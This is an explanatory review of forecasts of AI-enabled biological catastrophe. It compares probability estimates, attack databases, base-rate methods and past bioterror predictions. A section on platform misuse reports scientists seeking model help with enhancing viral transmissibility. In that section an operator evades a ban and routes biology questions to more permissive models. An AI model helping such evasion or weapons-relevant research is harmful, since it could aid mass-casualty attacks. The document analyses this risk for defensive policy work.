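# Quantitative estimates and forecasts of AI-enabled catastrophic biological risk

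## Which outcomes the numbers refer to, and how to compare them

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence helps someone cause a serious disease outbreak, on purpose or by accident. Some biosecurity specialists now estimate how much AI adds to this risk. They project the rate of past attacks forward, survey specialists and people with good forecasting records, or split an attack into stages, estimate the probability of each stage and multiply them. The results differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. Some of this difference is disagreement, but much of it arises because the estimates are for different events.

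In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming century. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

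The 0.3% figure is the chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and the 3.3% figure is the chance per century of an engineered pandemic that ruins civilisation. They cannot be compared directly because they cover different periods, and the two harms are orders of magnitude apart. Ignoring the periods would make the ruin of civilisation seem eleven times as likely as an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is impossible because any engineered pandemic that ruined civilisation would also be such an epidemic.

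### What an estimate has to specify

Before comparing two estimates, a reader needs to know what harm each one covers, over what period, whose actions it includes, and what the estimator assumed about AI.

Estimates usually define the harm by a threshold. Some use a death toll and others a share of humanity killed, and the period in which the deaths must occur also varies. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, counts any outbreak of a transmissible pathogen that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so an outbreak that killed few people would still qualify if it did enough economic damage.

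The measured disagreement between experts and forecasters can depend heavily on the threshold that defines the outcome. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject specialists and superforecasters gave estimates for both catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters are people with top records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, though the bar for the label varies between studies, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the tournament's median probabilities for engineered pathogens by 2100. For a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters said 0.8% and the biorisk experts 3%. For extinction, they said 0.01% and 1%. The medians therefore differed by less than a factor of four for catastrophe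 and by a factor of 100 for extinction.

The estimates also differ in whose actions they count. Parry and colleagues include both accidental and intentional releases under "human-caused". Righetti models only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s, falls outside his definition because too many people were involved. He describes the result as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk than an estimate of it. His baseline is 0.15% a year, half the institute's 0.3%. His threshold is ten times lower, but his range for the toll of a successful attack starts at 100,000 deaths, so few of his epidemics would fall below the institute's threshold. If both numbers were right, lone actors would account for roughly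 half of the risk, and larger groups, states and accidents for the rest. Explicit scopes make this comparison possible, though it is a rough inference across different authors. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy centre, also argues for being explicit about scope, because each combination of user and tool carries a different potential for harm and calls for a different policy response.

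The assumption about AI is the easiest of the four to miss. A baseline risk is estimated without assuming a particular AI ability, while a conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if something else is true. When the Forecasting Research Institute told its experts to assume that a language model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions about troubleshooting experiments, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%.

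A person's overall forecast has to equal the average of their forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely they think the condition is. Someone who forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the condition could therefore give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians need not obey this limit, because the median respondent may be a different person on each question. Most participants expected the ability only after 2030, so the two forecasts are at least plausible together. The 0.3% is out of date for anyone who thinks the ability has arrived.

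A forecast conditional on AI gaining some ability can reflect more than the effect of that ability. A forecaster who learns that a model passed a hard test also learns that AI is advancing quickly in general, and may raise their risk estimate for that reason.

Uplift, a narrower idea, is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Authors express it as a ratio or in percentage points, which can give different impressions of the same result. A rise in success from 5% to 25%, for example, is a fivefold uplift or an uplift of 20 points. Neither figure converts directly into risk, because an attacker would need more than laboratory skill. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a laboratory trial with exactly that result, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly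 more than double.

### From annual to cumulative probability, and back

If an event has probability p of happening in a given year, the chance that it does not happen that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one event in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the inverse, which turns a cumulative probability P into an annual one, is

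p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A constant annual chance of 0.3% over the roughly 74 years left in this century gives a cumulative chance of about 20%, since 1 − 0.997^74 ≈ 0.20. Conversely, a 1 in 30 chance over 100 years corresponds to a constant annual chance of about 0.034%, since 1 − (29/30)^(1/100) ≈ 0.00034.

Many people multiply the annual figure by the number of years. For small numbers the result is close, since 74 times 0.3% is 22% and the correct figure is 20%. The error grows with larger numbers. At 1.5% a year, multiplication gives an impossible 111% chance over 74 years, while the formula gives 67%.

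Converted to annual probabilities, the institute's epidemic is about nine times as likely as Ord's catastrophe, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but they are in tension. Someone who accepted both, and assumed both held steady over the century, would have to believe that about one in nine human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths ends in extinction or permanent collapse. Some people may believe that, but it is a much stronger claim than either estimate alone. The superforecasters' answers imply a much lower rate, with about one in 80 engineered catastrophes leading to extinction. Ord did not intend his figure to be precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that the purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

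Both formulas assume that the risk is the same every year. Few people who work on this subject believe that, because the concern is that technology will change the rate. The institute's 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 alone, and extending it to 2100 is an extrapolation that the experts did not make.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, handles this by letting the annual risk change over time. He starts from the tournament domain experts' median probabilities that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The annual risk for a middle period can be found by dividing the chance of avoiding such an event until the period's end by the chance of avoiding it until the period's start, then applying the inverse formula over the length of the period. For 2030 to 2050 this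 is 0.92 divided by 0.9878, over 20 years, or about 0.35% a year. The same steps give about 0.15% a year before 2030 and 0.05% a year after 2050. A constant rate over the whole span would be 0.14%, which hides the higher risk between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' answers (0.25%, 1.5% and 4%) give a flatter path of roughly 0.03%, 0.06% and 0.05%. The exact shape is somewhat doubtful, since each date's median may come from a different person, and a forecaster's view about 2100 is probably vaguer than their view about 2030.

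The table converts the main figures to a common basis. The last column gives the result of the inverse formula, assuming a constant rate and a 78-year horizon for the tournament's forecasts.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Whose actions | AI assumption | Published figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Any human cause | Whatever the expert expects by then | 0.3% | 0.3% |
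| Righetti, baseline | Over 10,000 deaths in three years | One year | Up to five people acting alone | AI below his danger thresholds | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Tournament experts, in Clancy | Over 1% of humanity in five years | To 2100 | Any, with an engineered pathogen | None specified | 10.25% | 0.14% |
| Tournament superforecasters, in Clancy | Over 1% of humanity in five years | To 2100 | Any, with an engineered pathogen | None specified | 4% | 0.05% |
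| Ord, in Wiblin and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Any, with an engineered pandemic | His overall view of the century | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |

### Expected deaths, medians and intervals

The probability that an event's death toll exceeds a threshold doesn't measure how far the toll would exceed it. Expected deaths include severity by averaging the toll over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that respiratory pandemics cause a global average of 2.5 million deaths per year. Most years have no such pandemic, so the average comes from rare years with enormous tolls.

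The same calculation changes how the two opening figures compare. At 0.3% a year and the minimum qualifying toll of 100,000, the institute's epidemic would cause 300 expected deaths a year, and more if epidemics exceed that minimum. If Ord's catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, its 0.034% a year would mean about 2.7 million expected deaths a year. The rarer event has by far the larger expected toll, so small changes in the estimated chance of the worst outcomes can outweigh everything else in a calculation about prevention.

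Expected deaths are a mean, but most published forecasts are medians, the middle answer among respondents. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or lower and a quarter said 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 0.3% and their mean is 2.3%, nearly all of it due to the 10% answer. Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, even though the person who gave it may know something the others don't.

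Righetti describes his baseline of about 2,000 deaths a year as expected deaths, but the number is the median of his simulations, with a range from 146 to 35,000. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, that range implies a mean nearer 8,000. Multiplying the central values in his summary, 0.15% and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, gives 3,750. None of these figures is an error, but they measure slightly different things, and a reader who uses 2,000 in a cost-benefit calculation will probably understate the average.

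Intervals are also hard to compare, because authors use the same notation for different things. Righetti's 0.15% has a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%, meaning that, given his model and inputs, he puts 90% probability on the true figure lying in that range. The Forecasting Research Institute's 95% confidence intervals around its experts' median describe how far the median might move with a different sample of experts. Such an interval narrows as a survey recruits more people, even if they still disagree by factors of a hundred, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the experts agree.

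Some surveys also ask each expert for an interval. This is common in expert elicitation, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as formal methods for collecting experts' judgments and combining them into probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) specifies that these intervals express the expert's lack of knowledge within the model, not the natural variation of the quantity from case to case. The intervals therefore don't account for routes to disaster that the model omits.

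### Two kinds of AI

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) separates the two kinds of AI system discussed in this literature. General language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help people find information, plan and solve problems in the laboratory. Biological design tools are specialised models that train on biological data and propose new molecules such as proteins. The main risk from language models is that they could spread existing skills to more people. Design tools might also extend what the most skilled people can do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, warned that these tools could enable people to create pathogens more dangerous than those in nature, perhaps within a few years, though the timeline is uncertain (NTI, 2025).

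Most of the estimates, including those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, cover only language models. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast of when AI will cross dangerous thresholds, covers only general-purpose systems and leaves design tools for a possible later post. One likely reason is that researchers can measure what language models do for people, by giving the models exam-style questions or running trials with volunteers, and forecasters can attach a probability to a test result. There is no comparable test for a pathogen that nobody has made. Design tools are also less mature. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, found that biological models still had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

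The omission could be large. When Righetti adds help with discovering new viruses to a scenario in which AI already coaches attackers in laboratory work and planning, his median estimate rises from 14,000 to 50,000 deaths a year. The boundary between the two kinds is also becoming less clear. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, reports that AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software, can already choose and operate biological tools at a basic level. Non-specialists with such agents may need less expertise to use these tools, and a forecast that covers only what a chatbot can explain will miss that effect.

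## What the record of biological and chemical attacks shows

A baseline such as Righetti's 0.15% a year requires an estimate of how often people attack with disease. Several researchers have counted the cases, and their totals range from 33 to 180 because they use different criteria for what to include. Very few of the cases did much harm.

### Counting the attacks

The most detailed early count is *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a US National Defense University working paper that Carus revised until 2001. He looked for every twentieth-century case in which a terrorist, criminal or covert state operative used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He defined this as a disease-causing organism or a toxin from a living thing. He left out open warfare, murders by health workers in medical settings, and suicides. He required each case to be confirmed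 by an authoritative source, such as a government document, or reported by two apparently independent sources, but accepted a single report for anthrax hoaxes.

He researched 269 allegations and confirmed 180. Of those, 137 were threats or hoaxes, and only 21 involved someone using an agent. Terrorists, whom he defines by their political, religious or other ideological motives, account for 27 of the 180 cases and five of the 21 uses. He could verify human illness in only one of those five.

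The Global Terrorism Database, which the START research consortium at the University of Maryland compiles from press reports, has a narrower rule. It includes only attacks that people outside government carried out or at least began, not plots that went no further. From 1970 through 2019 it lists 33 attacks with biological agents, which killed nine people and injured 806. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after COVID-19, counts more than 200,000 terrorist events of all kinds, so biological attacks make up roughly one in 6,000.

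START also keeps a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events involving violent non-state actors. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, found 565 events in it from 1990 through 2020, 123 of them biological. The biological count is almost four times the Global Terrorism Database's, though it covers 19 fewer years. The difference is largely because this database includes plans and threats, and classifies each event by the agent the person intended to use, even if they obtained a different one. Ricin, a plant poison that can't spread from person to person, accounts for 51 of the 123.

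| Source | Years | What it includes | Biological cases | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Use, possession, threats, hoaxes and interest, by terrorists, criminals and covert state agents | 180 (21 uses) | No total | No total |
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | Attacks that non-state actors carried out or attempted | 33 | 9 | 806 |
| Non-state actor database, in Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Attacks, plans and threats with an ideological motive | 123 | 19 | 59 |

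The paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses such counts to estimate an annual rate. It draws on a 2015 risk assessment that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, or about one of each a year. Other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. The paper assumes one incident a year with at most tens of deaths.

Chemical attacks are more common and deadlier than biological ones. Tin and colleagues count 434 chemical events with 965 deaths, an average of 2.22 deaths per event, compared with 0.15 for biological events. But *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds only 44 deaths in 353 chemical incidents over a longer period. The two death tolls differ 22-fold, so it would be unwise to rely on either average.

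### The main cases

In September 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to make local people too ill to vote in an election. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. This attack accounts for 93% of the injuries that the Global Terrorism Database lists for biological attacks over 50 years.

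Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and skill. The cult recruited trained scientists and, by an estimate that Righetti cites, spent about $60 million (adjusted for inflation) on weapons of mass destruction. It tried to spread biological agents, but Carus found no evidence that it had produced any. It did carry out deadly chemical attacks, including the 1995 release of sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. That attack killed 14 people, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* puts the injured at 5,500. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives seven dead and 500 injured, so a dataset can record the wrong toll even for a famous attack.

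In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and politicians in the United States. Five people died, and 17 others fell ill but survived. (*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives 17 as the total infections, apparently leaving out the dead.) The FBI's main suspect was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who had skills and access that few people have. Transformer calls the letters the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

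Carus describes R.I.S.E., a group whose two founders aimed to kill most of humanity so that it could start again. He finds plenty of evidence that people with such aims exist, and that they lacked the ability to carry out their plans.

Nobody has found a case in which a terrorist caused an epidemic, but states have caused them. During the Second World War, the Japanese army spread disease in Chinese villages to study the outbreaks, as Tin and colleagues recount.

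According to Righetti, the usual explanation for the rarity of attacks is that an epidemic attack is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, people rarely try. Another possible explanation is that few people want to carry one out. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. If difficulty has been holding back people who would otherwise try, an AI system that makes the work easier could raise the risk sharply. If hardly anyone with the skill wants to attack, the effect of AI depends on whether the people it makes capable are more dangerous than biologists have been. The record can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include people who gave up early or never started.

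### What zero epidemics in fifty years implies

The Global Terrorism Database covers 50 years and records no epidemic caused by terrorists. If each year independently has the same probability p of such an epidemic, the probability of none in 50 years is (1 − p)^50.

The rule of three turns this into an upper bound on the annual probability p, the value at which 50 quiet years would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, 6%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A true rate above 6% a year is therefore hard to reconcile with the record, though this doesn't make 6% a likely value.

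Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of a bound. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the data, which works out as

(events + 1) / (years + 2) = 1/52 ≈ 1.9%.

The Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. With no events in 50 years, it gives an annual probability of (events + 0.5) / (years + 1) = 0.5/51, or about 1%.

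Since the data contain no events, the numerator in both formulas comes entirely from the starting assumption, which is one imaginary event for Laplace and half of one for Jeffreys. Both assumptions are strange for this subject, because before any data they imply a 50% chance of a terrorist epidemic in a given year. Someone who already thinks such attacks are very hard might start with a hundredth of an imaginary event and get about 0.02% a year, which the record doesn't contradict.

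The table gives the chance of seeing 50 quiet years under different true rates.

| True annual probability | Chance of 50 years without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 6% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 86% |
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual probability of 10%, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.001%. The quiet decades on record are only about 1.65 times as likely at 0.001% as at 1%, so someone who thought the two rates equally plausible beforehand should now put about 62% on 0.001%. Yet with Righetti's central toll of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is 25,000 deaths a year at 1% and 25 at 0.001%. By the rule of three, ruling out 1% would take about 300 quiet years, and ruling out the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% would take about 1,000. Righetti cites a similar point from JASON, a group of scientists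 that advises the US government, which noted that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little signal.

The count of zero also depends on whether accidents are included, as they are in the institute's survey. Righetti lists the "Russian flu" of 1977 as a possible accidental release, and common estimates put its toll in the hundreds of thousands, above the survey's threshold. If it was one, there has been one event in 50 years, for which Laplace's rule gives 3.8% a year and the Jeffreys prior 2.9%, roughly ten times the experts' median. An expert who answers 0.3% presumably doubts that the 1977 flu was an accident, or thinks such accidents have become much rarer since. The disputed origin of COVID-19 raises the same problem.

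### Extrapolating from ordinary attacks

Another approach uses the thousands of small attacks to estimate the chance of a huge one. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, and a handful kill hundreds. Above a certain size, death tolls roughly follow a power law, meaning that the chance of an attack killing more than x people is proportional to x^(−a), where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in x therefore cuts that chance by the same factor, 10^a. If death tolls followed a bell curve instead, very large attacks would be practically impossible.

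In a 2013 paper, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard applied this idea to 40 years of attacks worldwide to test whether the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were an outlier. They fitted the upper end of the distribution to many resampled versions of the data, so that their estimate reflected uncertainty about the distribution's shape. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large since 1968. The attacks were therefore unlikely, but not extremely so, and the result held when they accounted for the type of weapon.

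The method can give a rough estimate of the chance of an epidemic-sized toll. Suppose that 25 attacks a year kill at least 10 people and that a is 1.4, close to the values researchers have found for terrorism. A toll of 100,000 is four tenfold steps above 10, so the chance that any one of these attacks reaches it is 10^(−5.6), or about 1 in 400,000. With 25 attacks a year, the yearly chance is about 0.006%. It would be 0.04% if a were 1.2 and 0.001% if a were 1.6. A modest change in a shifts the estimate forty-fold because 100,000 deaths is more than 30 times the largest toll in the data.

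All three answers are far below the experts' 0.3%, and they are probably too low for transmissible disease. The toll of a contagious disease depends on how many people each case infects and how well health authorities respond, so many outbreaks die out while a few spread to a large share of the population. Tolls from bombs and guns contain no information about that process, because the injuries they cause don't spread from person to person. Tolls from past biological attacks contain none either, since none of those attacks started an epidemic.

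A counterargument is that bombings are common because bombs are easy to make, so the rate of deadly bombings is no guide to how often anyone will manage to make and release a pathogen. It seems better to estimate separately how severe an epidemic would be, using Madhav and colleagues' estimates for natural pandemics, and how often someone might start one. Righetti's model does this, but it requires a guess at the number of attempts.

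### Missing cases, hoaxes and changing rates

Attackers usually want an outbreak to look natural, so some cases are discovered late or never. Carus reports that US authorities linked the Oregon outbreak to the Rajneeshees only a year later, and that Japanese police learned of Aum's biological attempts after the cult collapsed. A Japanese military attempt to infect members of a League of Nations commission in 1932 became public in 1994. Carus considers it virtually certain that his list is incomplete, partly because he relied on English-language sources and electronic archives. Tin and colleagues warn that their database, in which the United States accounts for 118 of 565 events, probably over-represents countries with established news media.

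An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would probably be noticed despite these gaps, although its cause could stay hidden. Failed attempts are missing from the record, and the more there are, the lower the chance that an attempt succeeds would be, compared with what the known cases suggest.

The literature also overcounts attacks. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), a summary of a later review by Carus, notes that many of the recorded events never happened. Hoaxes are an even larger problem because they come in waves. According to *Toxic Terror* (2000), a collection of case studies edited by Jonathan Tucker, the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes in 1998, up from one in 1997. Copycats on that scale break the assumption that events are independent. A successful attack might also inspire imitators, which would make the risk after the first one higher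 than any estimate based on the quiet years before it.

Hoaxes and better archives also make trends hard to read. Carus counted 180 confirmed cases, 153 of them from the 1990s. The perpetrators of 94 of those 153 are unknown, and he says nearly all cases with unknown perpetrators are anthrax hoaxes. He still saw growing interest among terrorists, because 19 of their 27 cases fell in the 1990s. At an earlier stage of his research, however, only three of the 12 terrorist cases he had found were from that decade. Part of the apparent rise may be due to recent cases being easier to find.

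The underlying rate can change as well. Chemical incidents in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* rose to 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021, so a 50-year average would describe neither period. For biological attacks, the worry is that new technology has made the older decades irrelevant. An estimate could use only the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but four years without an event contain almost no information. Laplace's rule gives 17% a year for such a short period, which is absurdly high because there is so little data. Forecasters who distrust the older record need another source, and for decades many have relied on expert judgement, with mixed results.

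### Suspected misuse on AI platforms

AI companies can see some activity that attack databases don't record, because they can examine users' requests before any attack happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude models for biological work that could support weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

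All five cases involved working scientists. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. In a third case, a much newer model took about an hour to draft a user's complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The other two researchers worked on toxins with possible medical uses. The filters let most of that work through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

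Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, makes a stronger claim than the company's report. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is more careful. The Times article quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling".

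It is hard to infer intent from counts of cases like these. Vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same questions, and Anthropic argues that a user who states a malicious aim is probably not very sophisticated. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

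None of the five cases would qualify for START's databases, which require violence or a threat of it from someone acting independently of a state. Most forecasts of AI-enabled attacks concern novices or small groups, whereas several of these scientists worked on state-supported programmes. The cases are evidence that such scientists want access to American models and can often get round the restrictions, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate of attempted attacks.

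The number of disclosed cases also depends on how hard a company looks and what it chooses to publish. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so a longer list next year might only reflect better detection. Anthropic also sees only part of the misuse. The operator of the platform in the first case regained access within days of a ban, then modified the service to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, doubts in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that stronger safeguards on frontier models would hold back biological threats as they might cyberattacks. He considers specialised design tools more important than chatbots for engineering viruses. Most of those tools are open-source, according to Transformer, and developers usually can't see how people use copies they run themselves.

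## Warnings of bioterrorism made before AI, and how they turned out

Officials and scientists were predicting a major biological attack long before chatbots existed. Several gave a deadline, and some also gave a probability. Nearly all the deadlines have passed without the predicted attack. The warnings can still have value, because a 10% forecast is compatible with no attack happening. How badly a warning failed depends on the event predicted and the probability given.

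### Warnings with deadlines

In 2005 Richard Lugar, who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, asked 132 security experts about the chance of attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that the median estimate of the chance of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because some experts gave very high answers. Of the 79 who answered the ten-year question, four put the chance at 97% or more and three put it below 4%.

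Lugar didn't define "major" or "numerous", but no reasonable definition changes the result. Biological attacks killed hardly anyone in those ten years.

The survey's best-known estimate is Lugar's statement that the combined risk of an attack with any of the four weapon types was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce these figures from the averages or the medians. If the four risks were independent, the medians would imply 48% and 67%, which may be where the numbers came from. Lugar warned in the same paragraph that the risks are not independent and should not be combined this way. The combined forecast is also harder to check. Booker and colleagues count no attack of any of the four kinds since 2005, but insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine truck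 bombs in 2007, and someone could argue that those qualify.

The estimates became more alarming as they spread. Lugar's press release, reproduced in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses* (2005), put the ten-year biological risk at more than 30%, which was the average; the median was 20%. Fox News led with the combined 50%, and Righetti cites that number in his review of earlier forecasts. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) collected later citations of the survey, including one that describes the answers as chances of an attack on the United States, although the nuclear question was about an attack anywhere in the world and the biological question named no country.

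In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent predicted that it was "more likely than not that a weapon of mass destruction will be used" by terrorists somewhere in the world before the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency" (quoted in Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). The commission thought terrorists were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

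No terrorist attack of the kind the commissioners had in mind took place by the deadline. This is open to some argument, because their wording set no minimum for the harm done. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator, and US prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that covers ordinary bombs in American criminal law. The condition makes the forecast even harder to judge, since anyone can claim that no attack happened because the world acted. The commissioners themselves didn't seem to think it had. In January 2010 they gave the US government a failing grade for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack.

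In the *Pandemic series* (2016), a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast of 81 users was a 32% chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020. Metaculus users also gave a 15% chance of a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020, and a 5% chance of an attack on crops or livestock by the same year. All three questions resolved as "no".

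In *Pandemic series*, the user Anthony asked two questions with later deadlines. The median forecast was 50% for a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025, from 132 forecasters, and 15% for a "devastating" one by the same year. In late 2024 both questions were closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. A median of exactly 50% is suspect, because people often say 50% when they have no idea. Booker and colleagues found the same habit in Lugar's survey, where answers of 50–59% to the five-year biological question were more than twice as common as answers of 40–49% and seven times as common as answers of 60–69%.

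In 2015 *Science* published a Delphi study by Crystal Boddie and colleagues, in which experts estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their own. Their answers covered most of the scale from very unlikely to near certain. This spread is more informative than the average, because it shows that the experts still disagreed about whether an attack was likely after seeing the group's answers. The ten-year period ended in 2025 with no known attack of this kind.

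### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

In 2002, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. His book used a stricter wording, an incident that would have "killed a million people", as quoted in Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against the Long Bets prediction in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

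*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a joint account, sets out their reasons. Rees thought that rare extreme events dominate the risk, and that biotechnology gives small groups the power to cause one without the large, conspicuous equipment that a nuclear weapon requires. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He also thought that an unprecedented extreme event is unlikely to happen before a given date, and that the public rewards pessimism because "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive".

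COVID-19 easily passed Rees's threshold, with more than a million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. The outcome of the bet depended on whether people had caused the pandemic. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed that they couldn't rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and postponed the decision.

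According to the journalist Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation for Covid-19, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on a rule for settling their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 Ridley checked the list and found that none had. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator* that month, Pinker (2024) explained that they had adopted a Metaculus question's criterion and deadline because their own bet was "too-vague-to-settle". He wrote of "my winning the bet", but accepted that this didn't resolve the scientific question.

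By then neither man's opinion matched the result. Pinker told Ridley he would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees said the odds had tilted towards a leak. The rule made it possible to settle the bet, but the outcome depended on whether health agencies would take a public position on a politically sensitive question, which most have little reason to do. The bet therefore doesn't show whether Rees's forecast was right.

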